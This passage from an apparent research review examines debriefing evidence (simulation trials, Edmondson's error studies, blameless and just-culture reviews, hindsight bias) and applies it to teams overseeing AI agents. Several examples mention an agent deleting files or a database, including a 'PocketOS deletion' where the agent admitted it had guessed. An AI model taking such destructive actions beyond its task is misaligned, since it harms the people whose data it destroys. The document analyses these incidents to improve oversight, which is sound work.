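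*Evaluation of two strategies for debriefing simulation in the development of skills* (Gamboa, Agudelo and colleagues, 2018) compared instructor-led debriefs with and without video in a Colombian hospital. The study put 24 professionals into eight teams, each with a paediatrician, a nurse and a respiratory therapist. Every team resuscitated a simulated newborn in three scenarios of about five minutes, each followed by a 15-minute debrief. For four randomly chosen teams, the instructor could also stop and rewind a video to point out things the team had not noticed.

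The two groups' checklist scores differed by 3.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 13.8 points in one direction to 6.5 in the other. The trial was a poor test of video. Both groups scored close to 100% by the third scenario, which left little room for a difference between them. The video group gained more after each debrief, about 34% against 26%, but it had started lower and so had more room to improve.

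Gamboa and colleagues also planned the size of the trial by assuming improvements of 33% with talk alone and 90% with video. A difference that large takes only 22 participants to detect, but the real difference between two competent ways of holding a debrief is probably much smaller.

Recordings have mixed effects in self-led debriefs. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which surgeons in training kept their robotic surgery skills better when their self-led debriefs included a video system. In another, video helped self-led learners with suturing. But watching themselves on screen can make people anxious and self-conscious, especially in front of colleagues. Some participants preferred to see the video alone before the group met.

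There is little advice on how to use recordings well. In Keiser's review of 113 debriefs, technology supplied feedback on the task in 52%, but researchers usually treated it as incidental and seldom examined how best to use it. If an experiment adds a camera and finds no benefit, the result may reflect the instructor's choice of clips more than the value of recording.

### Watching someone else's debrief

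In *The Effect of Filmed Versus Personal After-Event Reviews on Task Performance* (Ellis, Ganzach and colleagues, 2010), participants in the filmed review watched another person discuss that person's own performance with an instructor. They saw no film of that person doing the task or of their own performance, so the experiment does not test whether recordings of a performance help people review it.

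The participants were 112 students who twice played a computer game about selling beer in ten cities. Their score was the market share they captured in 15 minutes. Between the two games, the researchers randomly assigned 36 students to a personal review, 38 to the film and 38 to a break. Both kinds of review led to significantly more improvement than the break. The personal review had a somewhat larger advantage over the break, but the two reviews did not differ significantly.

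Students who were confident at the outset gained more from a personal review than less confident students did, but initial confidence made no difference to what students gained from the film. Ellis and colleagues had expected the film to offer more psychological safety, since it is easier to think honestly about mistakes when someone else is explaining their own.

This is an argument for organisations that run AI agents to share their debriefs. A company could learn from the review of another company that uses the same coding agent and cloud provider, without having an incident of its own. The benefit probably depends on how similar the setups are. In the experiment, everyone had just played the same game under the same conditions, so viewers could compare each mistake in the film with their own play.

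### When a record should matter

A record can add only what the participants could not have told each other, which in the experiments was often very little. A resuscitation lasted five minutes, all three team members stood around the same mannequin while an instructor watched, and the discussion started as soon as they had finished. Under those conditions, memory is a fairly complete source, and playback takes time away from discussion.

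Several changes to the situation would make memory worse and a record more valuable:

- **Long events.** People can recall most of what they did in five minutes, but not the order of events over an eight-hour shift.
- **Delay.** If the debrief takes place days later, participants have had time to forget details and to hear each other's versions.
- **Hidden actions.** Nobody can remember something they never saw, such as a command that ran in the background.
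- **Disputed accounts.** When two people or two companies disagree about what happened, more discussion may only harden their positions. The Army's numbered helmets were useful for exactly this reason.
- **No expert observer.** A self-led group has no instructor who watched the event and can correct its account.

None of the experiments varied these conditions one at a time, so the list is an inference rather than a finding. But all five can apply at once when an agent fails, so the simulator results give a team little reason to skip the transcript.

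They do give it a reason to prepare. With a five-minute video, an instructor can find the right moment by winding back. A long agent run might contain hundreds of tool calls, and a group that opens the full transcript in the meeting could spend the whole session scrolling. Gamboa and colleagues list the choice of segment as one influence on how much people learn from a video. For agents, somebody has to choose the extract before the meeting, and the others need access to the whole record in case they think the extract is misleading.

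The anxiety people feel about watching themselves on video may also carry over to agent transcripts, which include the instructions people typed and the requests they approved, sometimes carelessly. Letting those people read the transcript before the meeting is a simple courtesy, in line with what some participants in the video studies wanted.

### Reviewing successes as well as failures

Organisations tend to hold debriefs when something has gone wrong. Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, tested whether people learn more if they also go over what went right. The participants were 98 soldiers in two companies of an elite Israeli unit, learning to navigate on foot. In each exercise, a soldier memorised a route through about five points, then walked it alone without a map. The score depended mostly on how many points the soldier reached and how long it took.

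After every exercise, each soldier had a debrief of about 15 minutes with a commander. In one company, the commanders followed the unit's custom of asking only about problems and failures. In the other, they asked which decisions had led to success and which had led to failure, and each soldier ended by naming three things to improve or keep.

Over three increasingly difficult exercises in the second week, the average score of the company that reviewed both successes and failures rose 30 points, from 46.4 to 76.4. The average score of the company that reviewed only failures rose about 17 points, from 54.4 to 71.3.

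This evidence is weaker than it first appears because the army did not allow the researchers to assign soldiers individually. Each format had one company, so the effect of the format can't be separated from other differences between the companies. The company that reviewed both also started lower, and groups that start low tend to move back towards the average. By the last exercise it was ahead by 5 points, an effect size of only about 0.2. The test of whether one company improved faster gave F = 3.795 (p ≈ 0.055). Davidi, who knew the hypotheses, sat in on all the debriefs to check that the commanders kept to the format.

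A smaller part of the study is more convincing. The researchers asked ten soldiers from each company to list all the causes of one success and one failure. At first, soldiers in both companies gave around seven causes for the failure and about four for the success. A week later, those who had been reviewing successes gave 7.3 causes for a success, while the others still gave 4.0. Then the second company began reviewing successes too, and its number rose to 7.1. Because the number rose in each company only after the review format changed, a difference between the companies can't easily explain the result. The result does not show that the longer lists were correct.

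Ellis and Davidi argue that people rarely ask why something worked, because success seems to confirm what they already believed. But a successful exercise can contain errors, and a soldier may reach the right point by luck. Similarly, an agent might complete 50 database changes with a token that could have deleted the whole database, and a team that reviews only failures would not find out about the token until the agent misused it.

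The army also refused to allow a group that reviewed only successes or one that held no reviews. The study therefore can't show how useful it is to discuss only successes, or how much of the improvement came from practice.

### Questions about the task and questions about teamwork

A common piece of advice on debriefing is not to neglect how the team works together. Mete tested this advice with 168 students in 56 teams of three. Each team had 40 minutes to build a chain-reaction machine out of dominoes, ramps, toy cars and similar objects. The machine had to pop a balloon or turn the page of a book, and it earned more points for each working step. The teams then debriefed for 15 minutes, writing alone for half the time and talking for the other half, and built a second machine with a different goal.

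All the teams considered what they had intended, what had happened, which actions had helped or hindered, and what to do next time. One group of teams received only these general questions. Mete gave the other groups extra prompts about the task (such as designing and testing the parts), about teamwork (such as sharing information and helping each other) or about both. The scores below are averages, adjusted for the number of men and of students from quantitative subjects in each team.

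| Content of the debrief | First machine | Second machine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions only | 33.10 | 78.95 | 45.85 |
| Task prompts | 11.40 | 60.79 | 49.39 |
| Teamwork prompts | 35.00 | 49.87 | 14.87 |
| Task and teamwork prompts | 25.04 | 79.98 | 54.94 |

On the second machine, teams with only teamwork prompts scored significantly lower than each of the other three groups, whose scores did not differ significantly from one another. The teamwork prompts also didn't produce more teamwork. Raters who watched the videos saw more mutual help in the second round among teams with general questions than among teams that had discussed teamwork, with or without task prompts.

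This seems to conflict with the business course, where a guide to teamwork helped. The most likely explanation is that the teams were of different kinds. Eddy's students worked together for ten weeks, long enough for poor coordination to become an obstacle. Mete's students were a team for one afternoon, and their most urgent problem was usually mechanical, such as dominoes that kept missing a lever. Discussing how well they shared information would have used up time they needed to fix it.

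With only 13 to 15 teams per group, the experiment can't show that general questions are as good as detailed ones, but it does give a reason to begin with general questions and choose the rest to suit the event. If an agent deleted files because nobody had tested its permissions, the team should spend most of its time on permissions. If two engineers each thought the other was watching the agent, the team has to discuss how they work together.

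### Remote teams

Many teams that oversee agents work from several offices or from home. Jarrett, Glaze and colleagues (2016), in *The comparative effectiveness of distributed and colocated team after-action reviews*, studied 123 teams of four under six conditions, which included reviews held in person, reviews held at a distance and no review. Teams that held a review performed better and had more confidence in themselves than teams that did not, whether or not their members were together. The researchers had expected distance to make reviews less effective but found no sign that it did.

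With about 20 teams per condition, the experiment could have missed a small disadvantage of meeting by video. But that disadvantage is hypothetical, while a team that waits two weeks to get everybody into one room will definitely forget details.

### How long the gains last

In most experiments, researchers test people within hours. The few longer studies are not encouraging, but they are not very conclusive either. Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues (2022), in *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, trained students on a computer game about escaping from a burning office building. After each of four practice sessions, half the students held a ten-minute review in pairs, led by a research assistant, while the other half read unrelated passages of literature. About 12 weeks later, 84 of the 96 students came back and played a similar game set in a hotel.

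Over the break, the students who had held reviews lost about 56 points more than the others, on a task where trained players averaged around 1,300 to 1,400. Their scores then recovered faster, by about 16 points per session. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Muñoz and colleagues conclude that the reviews did not help people keep their skills.

However, the reviews hadn't measurably helped during the original training. Students who held reviews improved by about 10 fewer points per session than the others (standard error 40), so there was no clear gain that could last or fade. One possible reason is that every student saw a score after each session and answered questions about their own learning, including whether they had a clear objective for the next session. Answering those questions may have worked as a very short debrief for the comparison group.

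The students who held reviews believed they had learned much more, with effect sizes between 0.78 and 1.03. As with the preference for facilitators in Copenhagen, how people felt about a debrief was a poor guide to how they performed afterwards. A survey at the end of a meeting can measure whether people found it worthwhile, but it can't measure whether the meeting improved their later performance.

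The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from practising anaesthetists. In a randomised trial described by Muñoz and colleagues, Morgan and colleagues (2009) retested them six to nine months after a simulated emergency. Those who had been debriefed just once scored slightly higher than before (3.5%), while the comparison group's scores hadn't changed.

Memory research has found that people retain more when they have to recall something than when they merely discuss it, so Muñoz and colleagues recommend asking participants to summarise the lessons at the end of a debrief and to recall them again in the following weeks. A team that oversees agents can also build many of its lessons into the agents' settings instead of relying on memory. If the lesson is that agents should not have deletion rights, somebody can remove those rights the same day. Recall matters more for judgements that people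 have to make themselves, such as when to be suspicious of an agent's request for access.

### What short, repeated tasks cannot show about rare failures

In these experiments, as in most of the pooled studies, people usually repeated a very similar task soon after the debrief, which made improvement easy to measure. Teams cannot be retested this quickly after a serious incident.

A direct test of debriefs for rare failures would have to count the failures, and the arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose that incidents happen independently, at a rate of *a* per team per year with one format and *b* with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, researchers would need roughly:

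team-years per group ≈ 7.85 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

If a better format cut serious incidents from one per team per year to one every two years, an experiment would need about 47 team-years in each group to detect the difference, or nearly 100 teams for a year. If incidents were ten times rarer, it would need about 470 team-years in each group. No hospital or software company is likely to run such an experiment, so researchers use simulations, such as mannequin exercises and beer games.

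The simulated tasks also have clear results, since a soldier either found the point or missed it. Ellis and Davidi limit their conclusions to situations with definite right and wrong answers. After an agent failure, the cause may be uncertain for weeks, and a team can settle on a false explanation in the debrief. Experiments that show participants their score after each round will rarely detect that kind of error.

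The stakes were also low, as in most of the pooled studies. The Israeli soldiers were a partial exception because they could be dismissed from the unit for failing the final navigation exam, but their mistakes harmed nobody else. Finding out whether a facilitator makes it easier to speak when more is at stake requires studies of real workplaces.

The participants in these experiments could change only their own behaviour, not the building, the route or the rules of the beer market. A team that oversees an agent can also change permissions, approvals and tools, which may prevent more failures than any improvement in the team's skill. None of the experimenters measured whether a debrief led people to make such changes. In the closest equivalent, each soldier named three points before going back out to navigate.

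## Field studies of psychological safety, blame and the conduct of facilitators

People rarely risk anything by answering honestly in a training exercise, but at work, an engineer who admits to issuing the wrong token may be telling the manager who sets their pay. Researchers have studied how this risk affects what people say in hospitals, factories and fire stations. Most of their evidence is correlational, and few measured whether a team performed better afterwards.

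### Why better-led hospital units reported more errors

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, joined a project counting medication errors in hospitals. She expected units with good leadership and working relationships to have fewer errors, but they had more. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises the paper she published in 1996.

Her eight units came from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. The units' rates of errors that had harmed a patient, or could have, ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days. In a survey, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists rated their units. The investigators tended to find more errors in units where the nurse manager's coaching was rated higher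 (a rank correlation of 0.74).

Edmondson's explanation was that a count of errors depends on two things:

detected errors = actual errors × share that comes to light

Suppose one unit makes 20 errors per 1,000 patient days and 80% of them are detected, while another makes 30 and only 20% are detected. Investigators would record 16 errors in the first unit and 6 in the second, so the safer unit would look nearly three times as dangerous.

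Her data offer some support for this. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated strongly with the manager's coaching (0.79), while errors that the chart review also found correlated only weakly (0.31). Drug reactions that involved no human error were unrelated to how people rated the unit. Another researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, though one unit was clearly out of place.

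Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and that one nurse there who had made an error described being treated like a naughty toddler. In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Because units in the same hospital could differ this much, a company-wide statement about openness is weak evidence of how open any one team is.

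With only eight units, however, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.31 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.8, so coaching may have had no relationship with the errors found in charts or a strong one. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate actual errors from detected ones. Her study therefore shows that a low error count is poor evidence of safety, but it can't show that open units make fewer mistakes.

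*Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in which an independent review found 1,000 errors for every one that staff had voluntarily reported. If staff began to report two errors in every 1,000 instead of one, the number of reports would double even if patient care stayed the same.

A rise in reported failures can still mean that more failures are happening. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, a systematic review, covers six studies of medication errors. In four of them, better attitudes to safety were associated with fewer errors, the opposite of Edmondson's result. Several of those studies relied on nurses' own accounts of how often errors happened, so their results may also depend on how candid the nurses were.

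Teams that oversee AI agents can use their logs to tell the two explanations apart, because logs record some events whether or not anyone reports them. If engineers report twice as many near misses this quarter but the number of blocked deletions per 1,000 runs has not changed, the engineers have probably become more open. If blocked deletions have doubled as well, the agents have probably become more dangerous.

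### Psychological safety and learning in work teams

Edmondson defined psychological safety for teams in a 1999 study; the 1996 paper did not use the term. Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* describes how she distinguished it from closeness and permissiveness, which resemble it. A close-knit team is not necessarily safe, since people may keep quiet to preserve harmony, and neither is a permissive one.

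Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. She asked, for example, whether their team held mistakes against people. She also asked how often the team did things that help it learn, such as seeking feedback and looking for better ways to work. Managers outside each team, who received its work, separately rated its learning and performance.

| What psychological safety was compared with | Who rated it | Correlation |
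|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | Team members | 0.80 |
| Learning behaviour | Outside managers | 0.60 |
| Performance | Outside managers | 0.47 |

The 0.80 correlation is probably inflated, because people who like their team may rate everything about it generously. The outside ratings are more convincing. A correlation of 0.47 means differences in safety account for about 22% of the variation in rated performance (0.47² ≈ 0.22).

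Once Edmondson controlled for learning behaviour, psychological safety no longer significantly predicted performance. This fits the idea that safety helps by letting people discuss errors and ask for feedback, so a team that feels safe but does neither would gain little. But she measured everything at about the same time, so success may make teams feel safe rather than the reverse.

Later researchers have confirmed the association on a much larger scale. Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety* summarises a 2017 meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues, who pooled 136 samples and found that psychological safety was related to both learning and performance. *The Power of Team Learning*, in the Journal of Management Studies, describes a more recent meta-analysis of team learning, in which psychological safety and confidence in the team were the shared beliefs most strongly related to learning.

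That analysis calls these beliefs "drivers" of learning, which goes further than pooled correlations allow. A larger sample makes a correlation more precise but does not show which way the influence runs. It also found that teams keen to develop their skills tended to feel safer, so the keenness may come first and partly produce both the safety and the learning.

### Attempts to raise psychological safety

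To find out what causes psychological safety, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, ran an experiment with about 1,000 teams and 7,000 employees at the drug company Sandoz/Novartis. They randomly divided the teams into three groups and emailed the managers in two of the groups, asking them to meet one-to-one with each team member every week for six weeks.

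The emails came with a one-page guide. In one group, the guide told managers to ask what mattered to the employee as a person, such as career hopes or work-life balance. In the other, it told them to ask what was getting in the way of the employee's work. Managers in the control group heard only that the company was studying meeting habits.

Asking about personal needs raised psychological safety by 1.82 points, or 2.2%. Asking about obstacles to work had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The gain is modest, but the intervention was also modest, and managers were free to ignore it. Employees felt safer in their own teams but no more able to speak their minds in the company as a whole.

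The trial is good evidence that a manager's behaviour can change how safe a team feels, but much weaker evidence about performance. In the 2025 revision of the paper, Castro and colleagues report that safer teams also performed better and were more innovative. That finding comes from comparing existing teams, and the experiment did not cause the differences in safety between them. The trial did not involve debriefs.

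Attempts to make training sessions psychologically safer have had mixed results. *High-Fidelity Simulation for Medical Students* (2026) tested a special briefing before a simulated child wellness visit. Students felt somewhat safer after the simulation than before it (d = 0.38), but the researchers could not attribute the change to the briefing. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (2020) describes two workshops that taught anaesthetists how to challenge a colleague. Participants spoke up more often in a simulation after one workshop, but there was no significant change after the other.

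No published trial appears to have varied how safe a debrief felt and then measured the team's later performance. In the beer-selling experiment, Ellis and colleagues expected the filmed review to feel safer than a personal one, but the two reviews also differed in whose mistakes people discussed. A cleaner test would keep the event, questions and facilitator the same and change only how the facilitator responds when someone first admits a mistake. For now, the case for safety in debriefs rests on the correlational studies and the reasonable assumption that people can't learn from an error nobody mentions.

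### Debriefs in operating theatres and fire crews

Vashdi, Bamberger and Erez (2013), in *Can Surgical Teams Ever Learn?*, studied 250 surgical teams at a large Israeli hospital. Surgical team members work together for one operation and then join other teams, so the same team can't discuss its work and try again. The researchers asked whether people could carry the benefit of a debrief from one team to the next.

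Each team's score reflected how many guided debriefs its members had taken part in and how regularly. Teams with higher scores finished operations faster. The statistical analysis suggested that this was because members helped each other and shared the workload more, particularly in complex operations. Higher scores also went with fewer adverse events, but only in simple surgery. This may be because complications in difficult operations depend more on the patient's condition, which a better-coordinated team can't change.

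These are associations, and operations may have gone faster because the staff who attended debriefs most regularly were already more conscientious. Even so, the study is unusual in linking debriefs at work to outcomes that matter outside the debrief.

The debriefs concentrated on roles rather than people. A nurse who learns that one surgeon likes to be warned before a change of instrument can't use that knowledge with anyone else, but a lesson about what surgeons generally need to hear from nurses also applies to the next team. Vashdi and colleagues count IT response teams among the short-lived teams their theory covers. A team overseeing an agent could similarly ask what the person on call needs to know before approving a deletion, because the answer remains useful when somebody else is on call. Talking about roles probably also makes the discussion less personal.

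A single debrief may not be enough for a team to learn. Vashdi and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which one session of structured reflection did not significantly improve performance, and they argue that people need repeated sessions before they recognise patterns. A team that holds its first debrief after a serious incident will have had no practice at debriefing.

In the fire service, research has focused on safety climate, the shared understanding of how an organisation rewards and supports safe work. Allen and colleagues describe building that climate as the specific purpose of fire-service debriefs. Crews that debrief more often tend to have a better safety climate. However, a crew's leader usually decides whether to debrief, and a leader who cares about safety is likely to call more debriefs and to encourage safe work in other ways too.

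In *After-Action Reviews: The Good Behavior, The Bad Behavior, and Why We Should Care* (2017), Crowe, Allen and colleagues asked firefighters in a large American city what makes a debrief good or bad. The 119 respondents answered in their own words, and the researchers sorted their comments into themes. Among the good features, respect and a safe environment came up most often (30% of comments), followed by asking for honest feedback (22%) and accepting responsibility for mistakes (15%). Assigning blame was by far the most common bad feature (36%).

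In a second survey of 311 people, Crowe and colleagues linked good behaviour in debriefs to satisfaction with the debriefs and to safety norms in the crew. The same people rated the debriefs and the norms, so a contented crew could have rated both highly. The firefighters' answers are better evidence of what makes people willing to take part than of what prevents accidents.

### How facilitators behave

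Even trained facilitators tend to talk too much. *After Action Reviews: Current Observations and Recommendations* (Salter and Klein, 2007) reports on 40 platoon and company reviews at the US Army's Joint Readiness Training Center, observed in person and on video. The facilitators were enthusiastic and well trained, and some ran almost perfect sessions. But even among the most skilled, many gave the soldiers so much information that the review became a lecture or critique, which the Army had invented the format to replace.

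Prepared slides were part of the problem, because some facilitators seemed to feel that they had to cover all their material, relevant or not. Anyone who has spent a day working out what an agent did and preparing extracts from its transcript will also want to present them all, and the engineers who set up the agent may never get to explain what they had believed about it. It would help to show one extract, ask about it and show the others only if somebody needs them.

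Airline instructors varied just as much. *Facilitating LOFT Debriefings*, by Dismukes, McDonnell and Jobe, analysed 36 debriefs at five US airlines, held after crews had flown a full simulated flight. Crews took part more and analysed their own performance in more depth when instructors asked good questions and encouraged them. The influence could run both ways, since a talkative crew is easier to facilitate well. Dismukes, Jobe and McDonnell (1997) also found that crews responded well to questions but did not take the lead, although the airlines wanted them to.

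*Team learning*, by Hebles, Rossel and Yániz, is the most useful recent study outside medicine and the military. They observed debriefs in 23 Chilean work teams, with 112 members in a range of industries, and scored the quality of each session. In the better debriefs, the facilitator began by stating the session's purpose and the problem it would address, guided the group through the phases of a debrief, balanced questions with persuasion, and made sure that everyone took part. Small teams with varied expertise and closely connected tasks had the best debriefs. The score measured the quality of the discussion, so it can't show whether the teams worked better afterwards.

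The facilitator should state the purpose of the debrief, because people may arrive with very different ideas of what it is for. After a serious incident, one engineer may expect emotional support and another a disciplinary hearing. In *Team debriefings in healthcare*, Kolbe, Schmutz and colleagues (2021) advise against using debriefs to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder, so the facilitator should also say what the session cannot do.

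A facilitator who asks only open questions while obviously holding an opinion can make people feel quizzed. Many medical facilitators instead learn advocacy-inquiry, in which they say what they saw and what they think about it, and then ask for the other person's view. *Helping healthcare teams to debrief effectively* (Kolbe, Grande and colleagues, 2022) examined video recordings of 50 debriefs to see which facilitator actions led participants to reflect. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary, advocacy-inquiry prompted more reflection.

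*The Advocacy-Inquiry Rubric (AIR)* (2025) breaks the technique into five parts: announce the topic, describe an observation, give a point of view, ask a question, and listen. In a review of an agent's failure, the facilitator might say, "I'd like to talk about the token. The log shows that it could delete any volume in the account. That worries me, because the task only needed to read one. How did you choose it?" The engineer knows what the concern is and can still give an unexpected answer, such as that the setup page offered no narrower option.

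Drawing out quiet members takes some effort. *Okay, let's talk*, a study of short debriefs in the operating rooms of two hospitals, reports that in the worst-rated sessions people spoke mostly to the facilitator, often quietly, and stuck to uneventful moments and their colleagues' good behaviour. A facilitator who notices this can pass a question to someone else ("What did it look like from where you were?"). People also had to ask others to repeat themselves more often when teams held the debrief while the surgeon was still closing the wound.

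Facilitators can also be too protective. *How facilitators use healthcare students' mistakes to promote reflections and discussions* (2026) identifies suppressing discussion as one of five ways facilitators dealt with mistakes. Facilitators have to give honest feedback without damaging relationships, and changing the subject lets them avoid that difficulty. But *How team debriefings can transform anaesthesia culture* (2026) points out that psychological safety does not mean being nice. If a facilitator steers the group away from the most important error because the person who made it is in the room, the group learns less, and everyone may conclude that the error was too shameful to discuss.

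It is less clear whether the facilitator should be an outsider. In *Nursing Students' Perceptions of Clinical Debriefing TALK©* (2025), students valued facilitators who had not witnessed the event, because they seemed impartial and made it easier to speak freely. But the Army's facilitators have usually watched the exercise. When a team reviews an agent's failure, an outsider can learn the facts from a full transcript. This may be the best reason for such a team to bring in a facilitator, since the controlled trials have found no clear advantage for facilitated debriefs.

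### The dispute over blameless reviews

Software companies such as Etsy and Google popularised "blameless" reviews in the 2010s. Participants assume that everyone acted sensibly given what they knew, and they look for the conditions that made a mistake likely. Nobody is punished for what they reveal. Advocates argue that engineers who expect punishment will leave out the details that others need, such as the warning they ignored or the command they copied without reading.

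Hospitals had developed a similar view. In Harvard Magazine's *Inevitable Mistakes, Avoidable Harm* (2008), Gregg Meyer of Massachusetts General Hospital describes an error as the system failing both the patient and the clinician. If some mistakes are inevitable, the way to prevent harm is to add checks that catch them.

Critics of blamelessness object mainly that it can excuse negligence and shield managers. An engineer who repeatedly switches off a safeguard gets the same treatment as one who mistyped a command, and careful colleagues may wonder why they bother. If reviewers write only that "the approval process failed", they leave out that a director removed the second approver to save time, and that director may do it again.

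The evidence supports the advocates' claim about information fairly well. In Edmondson's study, voluntary error reports varied with the nurse manager's behaviour, and the firefighters named blame as the worst feature of a bad debrief. A research team led by Hannes Leroy surveyed 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals. Nurses who felt safe admitting a mistake to their supervisor were more likely to report it, according to *Nurses speak up when they feel safe, study says* (2013). All of this evidence is correlational, but the results agree across different jobs and methods.

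There is little evidence on whether blamelessness makes people careless. Edmondson's data can't rule it out, because the open units had more detected errors and nobody knows how many errors they actually made. The review of nurses' safety attitudes is somewhat reassuring, since it mostly found fewer errors where attitudes were better. But none of these researchers compared teams that never punish anyone with teams that sometimes do, so the first objection could still be right, though it has little support.

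The objection about managers is harder to dismiss. Allen and colleagues warn that a poor debrief can spread responsibility so thinly that nobody holds it, and can reinforce an inaccurate account of the event. In Edmondson's punitive units, the manager's behaviour was one reason errors stayed hidden, and a review in which nobody could discuss it would have missed that cause. Reviewers can address this by recording decisions and who had the authority to make them. A record such as "The director of engineering removed the second approver in March" is factual, and the team can see from it whom to ask for a change.

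Blaming an AI agent feels blameless because no colleague gets hurt, but it can shield people at every level from scrutiny. After the PocketOS deletion, a review could easily have stopped at the agent's confession that it had guessed. That review would have missed the overly powerful token and the instant deletion command, both of which people could change.

### Just culture

"Just culture" is a middle position, which safety specialists in aviation and healthcare developed before software companies took up blameless reviews. Its supporters agree that punishing honest mistakes is unfair and hides information, but they keep discipline for recklessness. The best-known version, by the engineer and lawyer David Marx, distinguishes three kinds of conduct:

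| Conduct | Example with an AI agent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error: an unintended slip | An engineer pastes a live credential into a test file by mistake | Support the person and make the slip harder to repeat |
| At-risk behaviour: a shortcut whose danger the person doesn't see or thinks is justified | Everyone approves the agent's requests without reading them, because there are 200 a day | Coach people and remove the reason for the shortcut |
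| Recklessness: consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk | An engineer gives the agent deletion rights on live data after being told of the danger, to win a bet | Consider discipline |

Julianne Morath, chief operating officer of Children's Hospitals and Clinics in Minneapolis, introduced blame-free reporting and at the same time published what the hospital would still punish, including reckless behaviour, alcohol use and knowingly working far beyond one's competence. The reasoning was that people cannot feel safe if they don't know what will be punished. Staff began to analyse small errors and near misses, and one clinical group started a log of "good catches" that other teams copied. The case is encouraging, but there was no comparison group and much else changed at the hospital, so it is unclear what publishing the rules contributed.

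The Belgian study addresses a central assumption of just culture, that a team can take rules seriously and still be open about breaking them. Infection Control Today's *Patient safety improves when leaders walk safety talk* reports Leroy's view that a climate of safety requires both. When head nurses acted in line with what they said about safety, their nurses felt less torn between following the protocols and admitting they had broken them. This suggests that an engineering manager can insist on approval rules, and follow them, without discouraging people from reporting a missed approval.

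A weakness of just culture is that somebody, usually a manager, has to decide how to classify a person's conduct. The line between a shortcut and recklessness depends on what the person knew at the time, which is hard to judge once everyone knows how the event turned out. A manager under pressure may also always attribute recklessness to junior staff. If the decision is made during the debrief, people will treat the debrief as a trial and prepare a defence.

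No study has compared blameless reviews with just-culture reviews by counting later failures, so the choice rests on weaker evidence. That evidence favours keeping punishment out of the debrief and publishing in advance the few kinds of conduct that could lead to discipline. If signs of recklessness emerge, someone other than the facilitator should investigate them separately, and participants should know this before they speak. A company that promises there will never be consequences may break that promise after a bad enough incident, and staff who have seen that happen are unlikely to believe the next promise.

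## Near misses, hindsight and whether lessons are acted on

Hindsight misleads teams in both blameless and just-culture reviews. A team that overestimates how visible a danger was will probably choose the wrong remedy. If everyone agrees the risk was obvious, telling people to pay more attention seems sufficient.

### Hindsight bias

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic demonstration. Students in Israel read 150-word accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read no ending and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same account with a sentence added that presented one of the outcomes as true, a different one for each group, so three of the four endings were false.

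Students who weren't told how the conflict ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Students told that the Gurkas had won gave that outcome a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those not told the ending. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, being told an outcome raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The increase was larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely, so people reviewing a rare failure may be especially prone to overestimating how predictable it was.

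The ending also changed which facts students thought were important. They rated the fact that British officers had learned caution only after heavy setbacks at 5.8 on a seven-point relevance scale if they believed the British had won, and at 4.1 if they believed the Gurkas had. After an agent has deleted a database, a forgotten token likewise looks like the clue that everyone should have noticed, even though the day before it was just a string in one of many files.

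Asking people to disregard the outcome barely helped. In a second experiment, 80 students tried to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, students guessed how other students who hadn't known the outcome had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Asking a team to forget how an incident turned out is therefore unlikely to help much in a debrief.

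People also misremember their own predictions. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated how likely various events were before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had occurred. An engineer who says "I always thought that token was a risk" may sincerely believe it but be wrong. A ticket or message written before the incident is better evidence of what people thought than their later recollections.

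Fischhoff accepts that some updating after an event is legitimate, since people can learn from an outcome how such situations tend to go. But the outcome can't justify believing that other people already knew it.

Attempts to replicate the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists three attempts. Two failed, including one by Seda and colleagues in 2025. The third, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the "ignore the ending" experiment with 890 people and found the bias again. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and a team could not correct its own judgements by 10.8 points.

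In his suggested explanation, Fischhoff compares reasoning back from an outcome to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone coming from the entrance could have got lost. An easy precaution, then, is for a team to go through the transcript in time order, stopping at each decision to ask what people could see and what else might plausibly have happened. Fischhoff did not test this precaution.

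### Outcome bias

Hindsight bias distorts judgements of how likely an outcome was, while outcome bias distorts judgements of the decision itself and can do so even when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 American students 15 medical cases and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated the decision at 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

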